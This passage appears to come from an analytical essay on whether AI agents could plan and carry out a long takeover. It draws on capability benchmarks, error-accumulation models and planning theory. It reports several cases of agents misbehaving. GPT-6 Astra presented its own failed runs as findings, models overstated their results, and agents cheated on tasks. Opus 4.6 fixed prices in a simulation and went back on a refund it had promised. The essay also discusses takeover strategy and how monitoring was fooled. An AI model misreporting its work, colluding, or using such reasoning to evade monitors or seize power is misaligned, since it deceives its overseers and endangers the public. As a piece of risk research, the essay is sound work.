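In its original paper, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Later, in 2025, it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed the passing code, none of it was ready to use as it stood. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few tests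 and poor code quality.

That model is old, and the gap has since narrowed. In early 2026, METR asked maintainers of such projects to review newer agents' code that had passed a popular coding benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have accepted about half of it.

Time horizons also depend on the type of work. In mid-2025, METR found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, so agents seem to be improving in a similar way from different starting points.

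METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rates the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently be almost acceptable without being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

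Both tasks call for a skill that a takeover would need, though neither looks much like a takeover. Judging an argument without an answer key is similar to deciding whether a takeover plan is any good before trying it.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a larger test, based on real work inside an AI company. It measures how OpenAI's coding agents affect its own research, including how often they finish the tasks researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human help, which appear in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

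| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because two data points are just enough to determine the curve, with none left to check it. The 2.2-hour horizon is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours that leading models reach on METR's tasks, and is close to METR's figure for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025. By this measure, agents in October 2026 were about as good at OpenAI's everyday research work as agents had been at benchmark tasks 18 months earlier.

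The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the recent benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam puts great weight on the 80% comparison. He reconstructs METR-style horizons from a broader index of AI capabilities and finds that, at 80% success, they are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, his reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That estimate is therefore about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table.

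These figures may overstate the improvement. As The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate. The figures may also understate the agents' ability, because some of the delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam also considers. If a fifth of them were, no agent could succeed 80% of the time at any task length, and the 80% horizon would stay short however good the agents became.

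Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the jobs that involve checking on a model in training, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Nobody has a good rule for predicting such differences. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests several explanations against METR's records of agents at work and finds little or no support for any of them, though it attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data. It is therefore hard to predict which parts of a takeover would be easy for an agent.

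### Open-ended work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's jobs. The tasks include planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics, and the models have to gather the background themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in October against Epoch's standards for its employees. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

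The failures are more informative than the score. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. People at Epoch can tell how much information is too much without a written rule, but the model didn't learn this from the examples.

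Both weaknesses would hurt an AI plotting a takeover. An AI that mistakes its own setup error for a fact about the world might conclude that a security team isn't watching when the AI's own probe was broken. And much of what coup plotters need to know, such as which officers will keep quiet, exists only in people's minds.

The models are improving at this as well. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch has partly automated it. But when Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, again none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall index of capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

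A separate Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gave models a single, much harder research problem. They had to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised, without having seen that method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the problem.

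These weaknesses are consistent with training that emphasizes work a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up may not extend to abilities that are harder to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that models will improve slowly at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, because sometimes only years of real-world impact can show whether an idea mattered, and no substitute for that feedback will be enough.

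If that is right, it applies even more strongly to political strategy, because nobody can run a thousand coups to see which ones work, as a developer can with small research projects. But researchers' experience at OpenAI only partly supports the argument. The Rundown AI reports that they complained about the agents' judgment, and that when they sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to humans. They said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

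### Simulated businesses and rivals

Most of these tests last hours or days, but Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a year of running a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers ask for refunds.

In the first version, which Andon Labs published in 2025, every model failed badly in some runs. A model might assume that an order had arrived when it hadn't, fail to recover and stray from the task entirely. In one run, a model decided that the machine's daily fee was a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. Running out of memory didn't seem to cause these breakdowns.

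By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a business going through hundreds of connected decisions. It finished the simulated year in the second version with about $8,000 on average, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. When several models ran competing vending machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. So agents had begun to handle opponents and allies by then, at least in a simulation with low stakes.

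The board game Diplomacy is a better test of rivalry. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A player needs allies to win, but any ally may betray them. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy.

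Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, chose its messages by considering only the current turn's moves, without modeling how a message might affect its relationship with another player later in the game. Its success is evidence that an AI with a short planning horizon can outmaneuver people who look further ahead. But Diplomacy has a fixed map and a small set of legal moves, and Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. People who suspected an AI of planning a takeover would be much less willing to trust its promises.

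### Networks without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far agents get in long attacks on simulated computer networks. Its best-known test is a 32-step attack that ends with control of a company's entire network. A human expert would need an estimated 14 to 20 hours to finish it.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports results for seven models. On a 32-step network, with the same limit on how much text they could process, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On a second network, which simulated an industrial control system and required seven steps, no run got past three. Two months later, the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step network.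 The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22.

This is the most direct evidence that agents can complete a long chain of dependent steps toward an illicit goal. But neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A long attack is a very different task when it has to be finished before defenders respond. OpenAI's agents did break into a live network, that of the AI platform Hugging Face, in July 2026, but one break-in doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

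### Staying hidden

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study that deals directly with opponents and secrecy. In early 2026, METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

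This conclusion was based on agents with very uneven abilities. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, which are the abilities a takeover needs most when people resist it.

Monitoring was part of the obstacle, though it had gaps. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. But if those systems had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The leading models lacked a human conspirator's great advantage of being able to think in private, because they needed to reason in ordinary language to do anything difficult, and the monitors could read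 that reasoning.

METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its finding about early 2026 may no longer hold. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. In some long-task runs that looked successful, the agent had cheated. This makes benchmark scores a less reliable measure of honest work, but a takeover would also use the ability to cheat unnoticed. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken such drastic steps to gain long-term power.

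### Too high or too low?

Benchmarks may overstate what an AI could do in a takeover, because agents consistently do worse when people grade the work, when the goal is vague and when someone is trying to stop them. The OpenAI figures suggest dividing benchmark results by roughly 18 for ordinary research work, which no one is trying to stop. A plan that people resist should need a larger reduction, but no experiment shows how much larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what they care about to grow, because people often disagree about whether a project lasting months has gone well. Lee points out that researchers also struggle to judge human workers in these situations.

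An 18-fold discount equals about 4.2 doublings, so it delays agents by only 15 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, the recent benchmark pace, or 21 months if each takes five, as in the OpenAI data. If agents improve more slowly at messy work than at benchmark work, the gap will widen, but they will still reach any given level eventually. The delay matters a great deal to people who need time to prepare, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could ever carry out such a plan.

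Benchmarks can also understate ability. METR's agents work within limits on time and on the amount of text they can process. In the UK tests, raising the text limit tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and required no special skill from the person running the agent. An AI with stolen computing power might face no such limit. AI companies also have stronger models than the public ones most researchers test, so METR's access to internal models makes its study more useful than most.

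Another problem with applying an average success rate to a takeover is that an AI planning one could choose the route that suited it best, whereas companies give agents whatever work needs doing. If the AI was excellent at software and poor at reading people, it could favor steps with results that are easy to check, such as control of a computer or money in an account, and leave persuasion to human helpers or avoid it. Its performance on those steps might then be closer to its performance on METR's benchmark than on Epoch's office work.

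Once defenders suspected something, they could change passwords, disconnect machines, question helpers and plant false information. Each of these would make the AI rely again on stealth and judgment, where agents are weakest. Benchmark results are therefore a better guide to what an AI could do before anyone suspects it than after. A company that has given its AI systems control of its networks should be more alarmed by these results than one that hasn't, because an AI with that much access could do most of its preparation as well-defined software work that looked like its job.

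## Do errors add up over many steps?

If a plan has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and a single failure ruins everything, the whole plan succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. By this reasoning, no agent could carry out a long plan. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

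By the same formula, small improvements in reliability per step greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete. At 99.9% per step, the chance of success stays above one half for about 693 steps, and at 99.99% for about 6,931. An ordinary exam would barely distinguish these agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

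The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that nobody repairs a mistake. Neither is quite true of AI agents.

### A half-life for AI agents

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the argument to METR's time horizons. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

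S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate:

t = h · ln p / ln ½

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

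The table tests the 80% prediction. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread that tracks METR's results, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
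| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | About 1.2 hours |

The prediction is too high every time, and by a growing factor, but GPT-5 is weak evidence against the model. The 95% confidence interval for its 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44, and METR measured it before fixing a mistake that lowered 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the older data, and on the resulting curve GPT-5's 80% horizon is 0.29 of its 50% horizon, close to Ord's 0.32. The gap for Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the model.

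### What the mismatch may mean

Some of the gap probably comes from odd failures on easy tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons without its failures on the shortest tasks, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from a 50% horizon of nine, so most of the mismatch disappears. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks also push the measured 80% horizon down.

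Another possibility is that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, *k*:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

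However, the hazard rate can fall across a set of tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. On half of them it has a 1% chance of failing each minute, and on the other half a 10% chance. At first, 5.5% of the attempts fail per minute. After half an hour, nearly all the attempts at the hard tasks have failed and most of those still running are easy, so the rate is down to 1.5% even though the agent hasn't become more reliable at any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

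Zhao proves that METR's curves can't distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one, even if some tasks are much harder than others. According to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the measured horizon is shorter by a factor of only about 2.4.

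Agents' results on a given task are thus more consistent than a constant hazard rate allows. Zhao finds no evidence that the rate falls within a task, and some evidence from five leading models that it rises. That evidence depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even if the rise is real, the cause could be either that mistakes pile up as an agent works or that longer tasks are harder for AI per minute of human time.

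The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a very large difference far from it. The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The last row uses METR's usual curve, with its slope chosen to match the second row at 80%.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |
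| Hamilton's curve, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 1 in 1,400 |
| METR's curve | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 1 in 19 |

Hamilton found that the data favored his curve for seven models and METR's for seven others, so there is little basis for choosing between the last two rows. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The last column extrapolates far beyond the tasks used to fit these curves. Whether a year-long plan seems practically impossible for such an agent or seems to have a fair chance therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

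### Long runs of simple steps

METR's tasks mix many skills, so they can't show whether agents fail because they choose bad plans or because they make mistakes while following good ones. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave each model a list pairing common words with numbers. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

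The models also became less accurate per step as they went along, whereas the qⁿ formula assumes constant accuracy. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong. The more mistakes the invented answers contained, the more new ones the models made at turn 100. Very large models remained almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but still did worse when the history contained mistakes. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

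This effect would make a long plan more likely to fail than a constant error rate would, because one mistake would make the next more likely. But models trained to reason before they answer didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The best of them, GPT-5, could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% success. If its errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432 numbers.

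A follow-up, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), measured success against the number of steps in 10,664 agent runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the qⁿ curve fit better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Most of the other cases looked like a sudden drop, with a strong model staying nearly perfect up to some number of steps and then failing. Success on shorter plans gives no warning of such a drop, which makes it hard for anyone, including the agent, to predict what the agent can do. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

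### A million steps without an error

Long plans can work even if error rates don't fall to zero. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

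MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. With an error rate of one in a thousand, its chance of getting through a million moves unaided would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. MAKER split the task so that each call to the model chose only one move. It then asked repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its errors go to a single rival answer, the correct move wins with probability

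1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins at about one step in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. MAKER did complete the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes would be enough for a plan a thousand times longer, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting has to happen at nearly every step. Two copies that each make a thousand decisions before a vote will rarely agree on all of them, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained very little from majority voting on answers that required many additions.

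MAKER is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't carry out long plans because small errors must accumulate. It is much weaker evidence that they could carry out a takeover, because the system received the strategy for the puzzle in advance, every move had the same form, and a short computer program could have done the same job. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested the execution of a plan and left the insight needed to devise one to later work.

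Voting also doesn't correct errors that the copies share. One move in the puzzle took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. MAKER reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which are signs of a confused model. But if every copy of an AI wrongly believed that nobody was monitoring a network, they would all vote to break in, and discarding such answers wouldn't help.

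### Mistakes that end the plan

An agent can also fix errors after they happen by checking its work and retrying. If a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and fix the bug. In its original 2025 study, METR found newer models much better than an older GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. People may still be better at this than models. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be 0.4%, but the measured rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) Part of the difference between the predicted and measured rates may come from averaging over people of different ability.

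Other errors cannot be corrected. A covert plan may include several steps where discovery would end it, such as the first attempt to copy the AI out of its developer's computers.

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success. If every failure is final, the plan has a 0.003% chance of succeeding. If the AI can instead try 97 of the steps up to four times each, it has a 99% chance of completing all 97, and would need about 11 extra attempts. The other three steps allow only one attempt, so the chance of passing all three is 0.9³, or 73%, and the whole plan has a 72% chance of succeeding. Making the 97 repeatable steps perfect would raise the plan's chance by less than one percentage point, while making the other three 99% reliable would raise it to 96%.

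This assumes that failures on the ordinary steps are harmless, but a failed login or a rejected payment can attract attention. The table adds a chance that any one failure on those 97 steps exposes the AI and ends the plan.

| Chance that a failed attempt exposes the AI | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% |

At 10%, the ordinary steps are a bigger obstacle than the three critical ones. The numbers are the same if the AI sometimes misses a failure and builds on the bad result. Agents still do this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, presented its own failed runs to Epoch AI as a finding.

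An AI caught attempting a takeover may get another chance, depending on how people respond. Hitler and Chávez both failed openly, went to prison and later took power, because the governments they had attacked let them try again. In AI 2027, researchers catch Agent-4 and a committee votes to keep using it. If a developer shut down and retrained any AI it caught, discovery would set the AI back much further, although copies the developer didn't find could continue.

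The example also assumes that failures are random, so that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that casts doubt on this. When a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from tasks the model can't do. If one step in a hundred were like that, the AI would have a 38% chance of getting through the 97 ordinary steps without meeting one, and it would have to find a way around any it did meet.

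## Must a long undertaking be planned in advance?

An AI that finds a way around a step it can't do has to change its plan. How much this matters depends on how much of the plan it needed in advance. Luttwak's coup plotters are near one extreme, since they settle almost every decision beforehand, which engineers call open-loop planning. Cortés was near the other. He knew what he wanted and worked out how to get it as events unfolded. This is closed-loop replanning, in which an agent acts, observes the result and revises its plan. If a takeover can work that way, an AI might complete an undertaking that lasts years while looking only days or weeks ahead.

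### Plan, take one step, plan again

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used a formal version of this method since the 1980s. Engineers call it model predictive control or receding-horizon control, and Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, sets out the procedure. The controller measures the current state of the system and predicts where different sequences of the next *n* actions would lead. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost

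c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁ + V(xₙ)

where each *c* is the cost of one step, xₙ is the predicted state after *n* steps, and V estimates the cost of carrying on from there. The controller then takes only the first action, discards the rest of the plan, measures the new state and starts again. With n = 10, a controller that runs for 1,000 steps makes 1,000 short plans and never a long one.

Planning only a short way ahead can lose very little. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares a controller that knows only the next few disturbances, such as gusts of wind, with one that knows all of them from the start. The benefit of each extra step of foresight shrinks exponentially, so the look-ahead needed to keep the total loss below a fixed limit grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. If each extra step halved the average loss, for example, a task of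 1,000 steps might need a look-ahead of 10 steps, and a task of a million steps might need 20. The result holds even if an opponent picks the disturbances to do as much harm as possible.

Yu and colleagues assume that the controller's short-range predictions are exact. In *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, Zhang, Li and Li (2021) allow for prediction errors and find that the damage an error does shrinks exponentially the further ahead the predicted step is.

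However, these proofs cover linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and they assume that the controller can always bring the system back under control. The opponent can disturb the system but can't switch it off. These assumptions fit an AI attempting a takeover poorly, because its developer might find out what it is doing and switch it off.

The estimate V can make up for a very short look-ahead. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), in linear systems without constraints, the right V makes a controller that looks one step ahead choose the same action as one that plans over an infinite horizon. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave a planner a learned estimate of long-run value in a harder simulated task with obstacles. Looking five steps ahead worked much better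 than looking one step ahead, but looking nine steps ahead eventually worked no better than five.

### What a short look-ahead misses

Suppose a car is traveling through fog at 30 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. Stopping takes 90 meters, but the driver can see only 60. If a wall comes into view, the car will hit it no matter how often the driver replans.

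The driver can prevent this without a longer view by never exceeding 24 meters per second, because at that speed the car can stop in about 58 meters, which is within the visible stretch of road. Fink gives a mathematical example of the same problem and solution. A controller that looks five steps ahead reaches a state from which no permitted action keeps it within its limits. The solution is to require every short plan to end in a state from which the controller can stay within its limits indefinitely. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that replanning alone doesn't guarantee this.

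An agent that looks only a short way ahead can also miss a distant reward. If it has to take 100 unrewarded steps to reach a valuable region but sees only 20 steps ahead, it has no reason to start unless its estimate V is higher for states closer to that region.

The loss from planning only a short way ahead depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari prove limits on this loss for agents with accurate models. The limits depend on the pattern of rewards, how actions change the world, and how the two interact.

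### How AI agents keep long work on course

Today's AI agents do much of their replanning in ordinary language. A coding agent typically writes a task list, works on one item, runs tests, records what it learned in a file and revises the list. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process, a new session can read the file and continue.

Agents in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, can also save notes. Claude Opus 4.6 lasted the whole simulated year, but some earlier models lost track of their orders despite having notes. Notes help an agent remember its plan, but the agent still has to check them against what has happened.

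Revision can also come too late to fix an early mistake. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Some links looked like the best next step but led away from the answer. When the model chose one step at a time, it often followed one of these links on its first move and rarely recovered. Keeping several promising paths open helped only a little, because the model still ranked them by how good each step looked. Simulating a few steps beyond each option helped much more.

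When Wang and colleagues forced the methods to start with a correct move, all of them did equally well, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap. So most of the benefit of looking ahead came from that one early decision.

They then built a planner that simulates possible futures, uses the results to choose the next action, takes only that action, and then plans again. Meta's small LLaMA-8B model with this planner often outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step.

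Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that a little look-ahead can matter more than a bigger model, but weaker evidence that today's models lack look-ahead. They define "reasoning" as choosing whichever next step scores best, but a model that thinks before it acts can consider consequences several steps away. The agents in their experiments could also simulate the results of their actions exactly, which nobody plotting against a government can do.

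### When looking further ahead makes things worse

If an agent's predictions are poor, a long plan can be worse than a short one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can happen even when computation is unlimited and only long-run results count.

They use two discount factors. The first, 0.99 in their experiments, is used to measure how well the agent actually does. The agent plans with the second, which can be lower. The agent estimates from limited experience how its actions change the world, then follows the plan that would be best if those estimates were exact.

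The problem is overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. If the agent plans with a discount factor of 0, only one plan can be best, which is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. As the factor rises, more plans could be best, depending on how the world works. In a world with ten states and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 plans, and at least 256 of them could be best when the factor is close to 1. An agent that uses poor data to choose among hundreds of plans will probably pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data. For the same reason, if hundreds of people guess ten coin tosses, the winner will look talented.

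Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two parts. One part shrinks to zero as the planning factor γ approaches the true one. The other grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² and is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 but multiplies the second part by at least 100. The agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset that increase. Actual losses can be far below the limit, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

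In 1,000 randomly generated worlds, the best planning factor rose as the agent got more data, but on average it stayed below 0.65. That is an effective horizon of less than three steps, while the true horizon was 100. Random worlds probably exaggerate how well short horizons work. Each action in them can lead to any of five states out of ten, so earlier choices soon stop mattering and a long project gains little.

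Other experiments found longer but still limited horizons. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026), which controls simulated machines using a learned model of how they move, did best when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of its usual six lowered its scores on three of four tasks by 9% to 86%. In *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), looking 20 steps ahead worked best when predictions were very noisy, and results got worse between 30 and 100 steps. With more accurate predictions, looking further ahead generally helped.

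An AI that understands people and institutions poorly would therefore gain little from a detailed five-year plan, and might do better without one. If it understood them well, it could benefit from planning further ahead, but only as far as the world is predictable.

### Is the distant future too unpredictable to plan for?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that long-range planning would give an AI little advantage. In weather forecasting, sophisticated models easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for dates further ahead, until the best forecast is close to the historical average. They think that in business and politics, too, even a perfect reasoner can't do much better than a rule of thumb past some point.

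Pinball shows how strict the limits on prediction can be. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely makes only one more bounce predictable.

Barak and Edelman's claim is about whether an AI would win against people who have AI help, not whether it could make long-term plans. They imagine one company run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. The second company has superhuman help with every task whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. The first has an advantage only in long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter least. An AI attempting a takeover would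 have to defeat people with this kind of help, not people as they are today.

As evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that executives could score lower than doctors even if intelligence is very useful to executives, because companies also select for qualities such as charisma, and few people are exceptional in every way. The scores are also weak evidence about minds far outside the human range. AI Impacts concludes that the AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but that the argument doesn't show it to be close to zero.

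Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the comparison with weather leaves out growth. Weather varies within limits, so the effects of today's conditions eventually fade, but resources and technology can accumulate for a very long time, as they have over centuries of economic growth. Someone who can't predict politics in 2036 can still predict that more money, computing power and knowledge will probably help.

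Barak replied that a simple rule can capture the predictable part of such trends, and the rest is noise that no amount of intelligence can predict. This seems right, but it makes long-term strategy easier for an AI too. An AI could follow a rule like "gather resources and keep your options open" without forecasting any particular event. Barak's argument is a reason to doubt takeover stories that depend on a long chain of precisely predicted human reactions, but not ones in which an AI gradually builds up its position.

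Another reader of the essay similarly argued that if long, intricate plans give an AI no advantage, a capable AI will choose short, simple plans in areas where it is stronger, such as breaking into computer networks. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control chaotic weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust their actions every day. Closed-loop replanning works for the same reason, since each new observation lets the planner correct errors before they grow too large.

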